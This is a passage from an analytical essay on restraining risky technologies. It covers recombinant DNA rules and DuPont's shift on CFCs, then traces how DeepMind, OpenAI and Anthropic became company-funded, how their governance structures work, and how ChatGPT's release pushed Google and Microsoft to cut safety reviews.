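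By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that predictable rules helped the industry grow. The universities may explain more of the growth, but the rules clearly did not drive companies away or hold the industry back much. Cambridge had lost many of its factories, and by 1982 even the mayor who had led the opposition wanted the industry's jobs and taxes.

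### How DuPont came to support a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and blow bubbles into insulating foam. They were cheap and nontoxic. DuPont, an American chemical company, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift high into the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

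In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace DuPont's response over the next two decades. The company helped pay for research into the theory and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. But customers began to abandon CFCs in 1975, when the household products maker Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its sprays. Other large companies followed, and as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk. The federal government then banned most aerosol uses.

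European governments did not impose a similar ban, and by one estimate American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of theirs. The ban also left them with more factory capacity than they needed, which kept CFC prices low for over a decade. DuPont had found alternatives. According to Dialogue Earth, it identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But the alternatives were more expensive, some were also toxic, and customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. In the early 1980s new studies predicted less ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

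British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers were still arguing about the cause, but the hole alarmed the public and made strict American rules look likely. In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumption. That September the company announced its support for an international limit. DuPont (1986) said that neither the market nor regulation had given it a reason to bring substitutes to market, and that it could do so in about five years with the right incentives.

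An invented example shows how much a limit could be worth to such a company. Suppose it sells 100 million pounds of a CFC each year at $1 a pound and makes a profit of 5 cents a pound, or $5 million a year. It could also sell a substitute for $6 a pound that costs $5 a pound to make, but nobody buys the substitute as long as any producer offers the CFC. If the company stops making CFCs on its own, its rivals take its customers and it loses the $5 million. But if a treaty removes the CFC everywhere and the company sells only 40 million pounds of the substitute, it earns $40 million a year. The extra $35 million would pay for a $200 million factory in about six years. A refrigerator that needs half a pound would cost only $2.50 more to make, so its buyer would hardly notice.

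DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. They were difficult to make and needed expensive new plants, which would keep out smaller competitors. DuPont also earned little on CFCs, so Arrow's replacement effect, in which a firm avoids innovations that would displace its own profits, gave it little reason to hold back.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported it, partly because the alternative was a faster phase-out under American law alone. The critical case study *Du Pont* points out that the company was still telling Congress that year that there was no immediate crisis. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont promised to stop all CFC production. In the Los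 Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the environmental lawyer David Doniger said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all". Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000 and to help poorer countries pay for the change. The protocol has since stopped 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

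DuPont said that it had simply followed the science, and one of its executives testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. They do not claim that profit alone was enough, because DuPont would have had no market for a more expensive chemical without the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives the companies a larger role, because governments could set a limit but depended on industry to develop the technology needed to meet it.

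DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Congress taxed the extra profits producers made as CFCs became scarce, and it limited some of the substitutes DuPont planned to sell. Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards. Instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement, they switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning the boards, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

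### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty found in both cases, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

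The biologists acted early and guarded against harms that never came. Their mistake was fairly easy to correct, because from 1978 the guidelines included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could comment on a proposal, the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the NIH's director decided. Collingridge similarly recommended that people prefer technologies and policies they can easily reverse, since nobody can foresee most of the harm.

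Governments acted late on CFCs. By 1987 customers owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs, the situation in which Collingridge expected control to be slow. Yet rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs within a decade. They could move this quickly because the substitutes did the same job with manageable changes to the equipment, so nobody had to give up refrigeration. The delay still did damage, since CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the ozone layer has not fully recovered.

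### The argument that restraint is futile

In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on dangers that could end or permanently cripple humanity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent. The world has many independent powers, and they cannot watch each other closely. If a technology needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody can develop it in secret, so no ban will ever be complete. Bostrom wrote that an incomplete ban may be good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but that with others, such as tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single violation could be fatal.

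The ozone treaty is therefore weaker evidence against Bostrom than it first appears. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Someone had broken the ban, yet the treaty still worked, and Bostrom would expect both. His claim is weakest when he applies it to every technology with large commercial potential, because governments often need only to make a product rare. It is much stronger for a technology with which even one careless user could cause a catastrophe.

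Bostrom thought bans would not stop everyone, so he proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive. He called this *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive early, because it could help with other dangers such as those self-copying machines.

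Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this passage dismisses bans too quickly. He compares a ban to a front-door lock, which is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. He also questions whether a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opponents of nuclear power did not get it banned in most places, but they made it so slow and expensive that companies never developed some types of reactor. A defender of Bostrom could reply that those reactors then had little commercial potential. Nielsen answers that this concedes his point, because public opposition had changed what the technology was worth. Johnson Wax's customers likewise changed what aerosol sprays were worth, before any federal ban.

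Nielsen's main objection to the proposal is that people cannot agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. Blocking sunlight might limit climate change but also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but many people would consider it a danger. Few people in 2024 would have called superintelligence protective, though Nielsen thinks it at least plausible that the world will need it for protection. The disagreement worries him because funders have begun to choose projects by whether they seem protective. He does not reject the idea, and considers fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety clearly protective, but he wants independent people to keep re-examining each judgement.

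CFC substitutes are a good example of his worry. HFC-134a spared the ozone layer but is a far stronger greenhouse gas, pound for pound, than carbon dioxide, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back the family of chemicals it belongs to. It was still an improvement, since CFCs also warm the climate. The same history also suggests how to change the order in which technologies are developed. DuPont stopped working on substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and resumed when it looked likely. Genentech turned to artificial genes because the rules made natural ones awkward to use. In both cases a firm developed the safer technology because it expected a restriction on the more dangerous one, so Bostrom's second policy may depend on the kind of rule he doubted.

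### Competition between countries

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that whether people control technology depends on the scale one looks at. A town, a company or even a country can refuse a useful technology for years. But countries and companies compete for wealth and military power. Over time, those that adopt more effective technologies grow, defeat their rivals or attract imitators, and those that refuse fall behind. Across many countries and decades, people can therefore seem to have had no choice, even though they were making choices throughout.

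American aerosol makers and CFC producers faced a mild form of this problem after the 1970s ban, when European producers kept selling to a market the Americans had lost. The treaty worked better because it also bound competitors. DuPont made this a condition of its support because it wanted assurance that European producers would gain no advantage. A better refrigerant also offered no country a military advantage. Gene splicing offered countries more, and when Cambridge restricted it, Gilbert went to England. Yet Cambridge kept its rules and prospered, which shows that a place can restrict a technology and still attract companies if it has something else they want.

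*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) answers the claim that technologies are inevitable by listing some that people have slowed or abandoned despite their apparent value. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, human cloning, early recombinant DNA experiments and medical research. In the medical case, Grace writes that American regulators prevented trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year.

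Genetic modification of human embryos is the hardest item on her list to reconcile with Dafoe's theory. It might give a country a healthier or more capable population, and no worldwide treaty forbids it, but countries have mostly not pursued it. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of babies. Defenders of the theory could say that the advantage is still small and would take a generation to appear, so competition has not yet had time to have an effect.

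Grace's list disproves the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. It does not show how often restraint succeeds, because she chose only technologies that had been restrained. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people tend to forget technologies that nobody built. Many of the technologies on the list were only delayed. Companies still build nuclear plants and sell modified crops, and recombinant DNA research paused for only seven months. A delay may be enough for a technology that needs more testing. But the vaccine example shows that a delay can do far more harm than it prevents, as Jones and Summers found for research in general.

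### What helped restraint, and whether AI has it

Four features seem to have made the ozone treaty easier to reach and enforce. Gene splicing had few of them, and frontier AI has some.

| Feature | Gene splicing | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safer substitute | For some uses, such as artificial genes | Yes, for most uses | Only for some tasks |
| Few producers | No, many laboratories could do it | Yes, fewer than half a dozen major ones | Yes for now, at the frontier |
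| Visible violations | Rarely | Yes, in production figures and in the air | Partly |
| Identifiable victims | None, though neighbours feared becoming victims | Not individually, but scientists could measure the damage | For some harms |

The substitute was probably the most important of these to DuPont, because it let the company profit from a limit on CFCs. DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. AI companies have no comparable substitute for frontier models. Smaller systems built for one task, such as reading medical scans, can be easier to test and may carry less risk, but no company can expect to earn more from them than from frontier models. Maxwell and Briscoe gave a related warning in 1997, that climate change would be harder to address than ozone depletion because the costs of acting would fall heavily on a few industries.

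AI is closer to CFCs in the number of producers, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Nielsen notes that one Dutch company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told him that ASML's lead is enormous and hard to copy, and he guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. But he points out that small teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years after its release, so a limit on today's producers would cover less of the danger over time.

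Violations are harder to judge. Scientists anywhere can detect a banned CFC by sampling the air. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot tell from that whether the company is training a more dangerous model or serving customers. Gene splicing was even harder to monitor, and outsiders learned of the UCSF breach only because of a rumour.

Victims mattered less in the ozone case than one might expect. Nobody could link a particular skin cancer to a particular spray can. People responded to a measured hole in the ozone layer, which became public before anyone had settled what caused it. Cambridge residents regulated companies although no one had been hurt, because they could picture bacteria coming up through their drains. Some victims of AI are easy to identify, such as people who appear in fake intimate images, but the larger accidents that worry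 many researchers have no victims yet. Collingridge's dilemma is at its worst if the first clear evidence of danger is the disaster itself.

AI also differs from both cases because the people who would have to agree have more at stake. CFCs were a mature business with thin profits. Berg thought Asilomar had worked because scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. He doubted that the model would work for later disputes full of economic self-interest. The 2023 open letter asked companies that had already invested billions of dollars to pause AI training. Armed forces also want the technology, so Dafoe's mechanism applies more strongly to AI than it did to refrigerants.

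DuPont's change of mind is still encouraging, since it shows that a producer can come to want the limit it once fought. It is also a reason to look closely at the AI companies that called in 2026 for pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI so that safety work can keep up, because DuPont favoured rules that suited its own research and would shut out weaker competitors. The rules protected the ozone layer anyway, but Congress and environmental groups had to push for stricter limits than DuPont wanted.

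Bostrom's argument assumed a technology that needs no large factories. Frontier AI needs large chip factories and data centres, so by his reasoning a ban or limit would be easier to enforce now than after smaller groups learn to train equally dangerous models with less hardware.

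## How AI research moved into companies, 2010 to 2021

Frontier AI depends on chip factories and data centres, which could make it easier to limit and also help to explain who develops it. In 2010 universities did most of the leading AI research, often on ordinary computers. By 2021 the most capable models came from a handful of companies. The founders of three of them, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had worried about AI from the start and looked for ways to protect their work from commercial pressure. All three companies still came to depend on a parent company or investors, mainly because computing power was so expensive.

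### DeepMind and its missing ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In 2011, Legg said he considered AI the biggest risk of the century. The company had investors but little to sell, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $600 million, according to IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google’s AI pioneer* (2021).

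DeepMind's founders tried to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most dangerous thing they might make. 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Google and DeepMind signed in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI. Outsiders never learned who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members. Three years after the sale, a journalist published an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

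DeepMind's managers then negotiated for more independence, proposing options that included a partial spinout or a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist, because leaving would have meant finding another funder. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million and a debt of £1.1 billion that Alphabet had written off.

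### OpenAI outgrows its donors

Google's purchase helped to create a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and several researchers announced OpenAI, which described itself as a nonprofit whose research was "free from financial obligations" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman, Musk and other backers committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

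OpenAI received much less than that. OpenAI (2024) put its early cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk, plus a little over $100 million in credits and discounts from cloud computing companies. Musk reduced his funding in early 2018 and left the board. OpenAI said he had a conflict of interest because his car company, Tesla, was becoming more interested in selling AI. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI was also at a disadvantage because many of its competitors belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for computers.

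OpenAI's founders had assumed that progress would depend more on top researchers' ideas than on big computers, but their own results changed their minds. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, and it had received 1.4 percent of that in cash donations. In March 2019 it therefore set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which outsiders could invest. A first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft added $1 billion later that year.

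At the time, OpenAI planned to focus on research rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. This plan lasted about a year. By 2020, OpenAI had to show investors some revenue before it could raise more money, so it released its first product, which sold access to its language models.

Most of this account comes from a post that OpenAI wrote in 2024 to argue for a more conventional structure, so OpenAI had a reason to make each step look unavoidable. The growth in training costs supports the post's main point. But the argument also depends on OpenAI's earlier decision, stated in its 2018 charter, that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because work on policy and safety alone would not be enough. An organisation that only studied other people's models could probably have relied on donations.

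### Anthropic starts as a company

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Amodei later said that while at OpenAI the group had believed that more computing power would keep making models better and that scale alone would not make them safe.

Anthropic's founders skipped the nonprofit stage. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the company's governance, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. In May 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. That was nearly as much as OpenAI had collected in cash donations.

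### Why each model needs more money than the last

A model learns by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts its training data well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who soon co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors fall smoothly as its developers use more computing power, more data and a larger model. These "scaling laws" made one kind of research much more predictable, and Arrow had named unpredictability as one reason why private investors fund too little research. The laws forecast only how well a model would predict the next piece of text, not which abilities would appear or what customers would pay for them. More computing power in training was still improving models in 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*.

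In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of chips, energy and staff for the models that used the most computing power had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold in five years, or 32-fold at the bottom of the range.

More recent growth looks faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. Chips have also improved, giving about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.4 each year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch reports. Developers have used the savings from better chips to train bigger models.

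In a hypothetical example, a laboratory trains a frontier model for $100 million. If the cost of training such a model grows 3.5 times a year, it reaches $350 million after one year, $1.2 billion after two and $4.3 billion after three. A donor who could easily afford the first model would soon be unable to help. Investors can provide such sums, but they want evidence of future sales, so the laboratory has to make something that people will buy. It then has to keep those customers when a competitor releases a better model, while the next model costs several times as much to train.

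The sums have since grown far beyond any charity's budget. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, or about $137 million a day, as much as all of its early cash donations combined. These figures include the cost of serving customers as well as training models.

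At first, sales did not cover such costs. In December 2025 Anthropic was projecting revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, so sales covered a little under half of its spending. By August 2026 the largest developers were planning data centres that would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says these plans far exceed the companies' profits, but concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on them.

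Universities released most of the significant models until about 2014, then fell behind companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87, or 91.6 percent. Five were joint projects between companies and universities, two came from other organisations, and universities made only one on their own. Stanford University contributed to 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, while OpenAI and Google released 31 in 2025 alone. Researchers at Epoch choose the models by hand, using criteria such as record performance and citations, so the figures describe the best-known systems and not AI research as a whole.

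### Who could overrule the investors

OpenAI knew in 2019 that investors would bring pressure. It set up its new company with what it called a capped profit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower limits with later investors. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. If it would otherwise have returned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million.

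OpenAI gave a safety reason for the cap as well as a charitable one. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that unlimited returns might tempt OpenAI to release something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose the same investor can choose between a careful plan that returns $1 billion for certain and a reckless one with an even chance of $10 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $5 billion on average. If the cap limits the investor's return to $1 billion, the reckless plan is worth only $500 million, so the investor should prefer the careful one. But if the careful plan returns $100 million and the reckless one has an even chance of $1 billion or nothing, the reckless plan is worth $500 million with or without the cap. The cap therefore discouraged gambles only when the possible return exceeded a hundredfold, which few companies ever achieve.

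Control of the company mattered more, and the nonprofit's board held it. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, which had eight members in March 2019, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Only a minority of members could own a stake in the company, and only those without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost everything they had invested. *An Open Letter*, from the critics at Not For Private Gain, later defended these rules as what kept the mission ahead of profit.

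The directors chose their own successors, so on paper almost no one except the state officials who supervise charities could remove them. In practice the board also depended on staff willing to stay and a partner willing to keep supplying computers, as it discovered in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

The charter also promised that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if its investors received nothing. This was an unusual attempt to prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival deserved help and how close it was to AGI. Two laboratories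 that each thought themselves the safer one could both make this promise and still race. The newer list of principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

Anthropic chose a different form, the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The law does not specify how much weight they must give that purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's company adopted the same form in 2025, when *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reported the end of its profit cap.

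The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who want to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, gives the example of Musk's offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that directors who distrusted Musk would still have had a duty to accept. In a public benefit corporation, they could also have considered how the sale would affect the public. But a director who wants to put profit first can usually do so, and only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

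Anthropic designed its trust to fill this gap. The company's 2021 investment documents already included an early version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, but it would not choose a director until 2023. By then Anthropic had turned it into a trust with five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, worth almost nothing as an investment, that lets it elect and remove some directors. It would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

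If the trust works as intended, the directors it chooses might vote to delay a model that had failed a safety test. Investors who lost money from the delay could not vote those directors out. The trust could replace a director who always put sales first. It has no say in everyday decisions, and Anthropic expected it to concentrate on extreme risks.

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Morley and colleagues explain that if the trustees neglect their duty, the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public cannot sue, although the trust exists partly to protect them.

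A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and the majority required grows as the trust gains power. When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not say how large that majority had to be. The size matters a great deal, because if investors need 60 percent of the votes, a few big ones might manage it after one expensive delay, while at 90 percent a small group of loyal founders could block them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a trust meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives could easily turn out weak, even if its designers were sincere.

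| Arrangement | Who could put safety before investors | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind inside Google, 2014 | An ethics board, for AGI only | Never made public |
| OpenAI, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Mainly the board itself |
| Public benefit corporation without a trust | The directors | Shareholders |
| Anthropic, as designed in 2023 | The directors, a majority of whom the trust would eventually elect | The trust for its own directors, though enough shareholders could change its powers |

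The founders also kept a large role. In its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic described a board of seven directors. The trust elects three, and the other shareholders elect three more in a vote where the founders hold a majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

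### Whether safety research needs revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a company has to sell AI to make it safe. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. Training them costs more than donors will give, and investors expect sales. Anthropic adds that a successful company can set a standard that competitors feel they have to match, which it calls a "race to the top". OpenAI says that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, and that it learned from its first product how much safety differs between the laboratory and the real world.

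Critics reply that even a careful new company is another competitor. In the simple model of a patent race between equal firms, going from two firms to three raises total spending by a third, but going from nine to ten raises it by only about 1 percent. In Loury's version, adding a firm also brings the invention sooner, which leaves less time for safety work.

The objection is therefore strongest against those who enter early. When OpenAI started, Google had few serious rivals in the search for AGI, and OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with it. OpenAI later credited its own progress with helping to create the "vibrant" competition in the field. Anthropic's founders could say that by 2021 Google, OpenAI and others were going to build larger models with or without them. But few companies were training very large language models then, so one more probably made a difference.

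These models assume that an additional firm changes only the speed of the race. If Anthropic develops a safety method that its competitors copy, or persuades them to test their AI systems more carefully, its entry might reduce the danger even though it speeds up the race. Its entry might increase the danger if competition forces Anthropic to drop its own precautions. The revenue argument, which OpenAI used to justify raising billions of dollars in 2019, sets no limit on how much a company should sell or how large it should become.

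Researchers need frontier models partly because the companies that build them are secretive. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims. Many other models are free to download and modify, so a university can do useful safety research without training one itself. Companies could also give independent researchers access to their newest models, so that more scientists could study the problems that appear only at the frontier without joining a developer or starting another one.

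## Company safeguards under commercial pressure, 2022 to 2025

AI companies designed most of their early safeguards before they had much to sell. That changed after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that drew an estimated 100 million monthly users within about four months.

### Why Google stopped waiting

Google had built a comparable chatbot years earlier. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on a program called Meena, later renamed LaMDA, and repeatedly asked to let outsiders try it. Executives refused, saying at least once that it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in late 2021 and started their own chatbot company.

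Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue, which was nearly $283 billion in 2022, and people who got a direct answer from a chatbot might click on fewer advertisements. Arrow's replacement effect, like caution, therefore favoured waiting. Executives also worried about embarrassment, because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce statements supporting Hitler. It is hard to tell how much of Google's restraint came from concern for users.

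In December 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI told employees that the company had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. But Pichai had already changed course. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that he took nine days to decide that Google should prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google could now lose the market by waiting. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* adds that releasing a chatbot had become less risky, because ChatGPT would attract criticism that Google would otherwise have faced, and people would learn from ChatGPT's mistakes to be sceptical.

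Google soon proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), and its top lawyer told the executives who reviewed new technology to speed up AI projects. In March 2023, two reviewers recommended blocking the release of Google's new chatbot, Bard. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports that their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to release an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and listed additional risks. Google released Bard to some users on March 21 and said it had limited the launch because of these debates.

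Microsoft had moved even faster, adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems they could fix later. He believed that being first by a few weeks could decide the long-term winner. In March, Microsoft laid off the remaining members of a team that had advised its product designers on ethics, though it said hundreds of other employees still did such work.

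Schillace's approach can work for ordinary faults. When Bing users reported disturbing conversations, Microsoft quickly limited chat length, and it probably learned of the problem sooner than it would have from internal tests. The approach would be reckless for a fault that nobody could fix afterwards. Google may also have changed its mind for a technical reason, since it said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years. But it acknowledged that it wanted testers to have Bard, even in an imperfect state, because chatbots were causing so much excitement.

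### The request for a six-month pause

On March 22, 2023, the day after Bard's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that developers followed them.

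*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) also named Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, as a signatory. The Decoder listed the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with three DeepMind researchers. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

No leading company paused. Any that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others, and nobody could check whether they had all stopped. The limit would also have affected companies differently, because OpenAI's rivals could have kept training until they matched GPT-4, while OpenAI would have had to stop and lose some of its lead. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The signatories quoted this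 and replied that the time had come, but governments did not step in, so no common rule removed the fear of falling behind.

Musk had incorporated a competitor, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched it publicly that July. This made his signature look insincere to many people, although a person can want a rule that binds everyone and still compete when there isn't one. DuPont had similarly supported international limits on CFCs while continuing to make them.

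Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted people to be able to discuss slowing down without being dismissed as scaremongers. He pointed to the Senate hearings that followed and to a poll in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He now wanted an agency that would approve AI systems as American regulators approve drugs, and a rule requiring chip sellers to know their biggest customers. The letter seems to have helped start that debate, but it did not slow the companies.

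### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to put safety ahead of investors. In November 2023 it had six members, including Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Much of the evidence about what they did next emerged in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

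At the request of other directors, Sutskever had written a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating poor conditions for developing safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing OpenAI's commercial side, at a time when she expected the stakes for safety to rise. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

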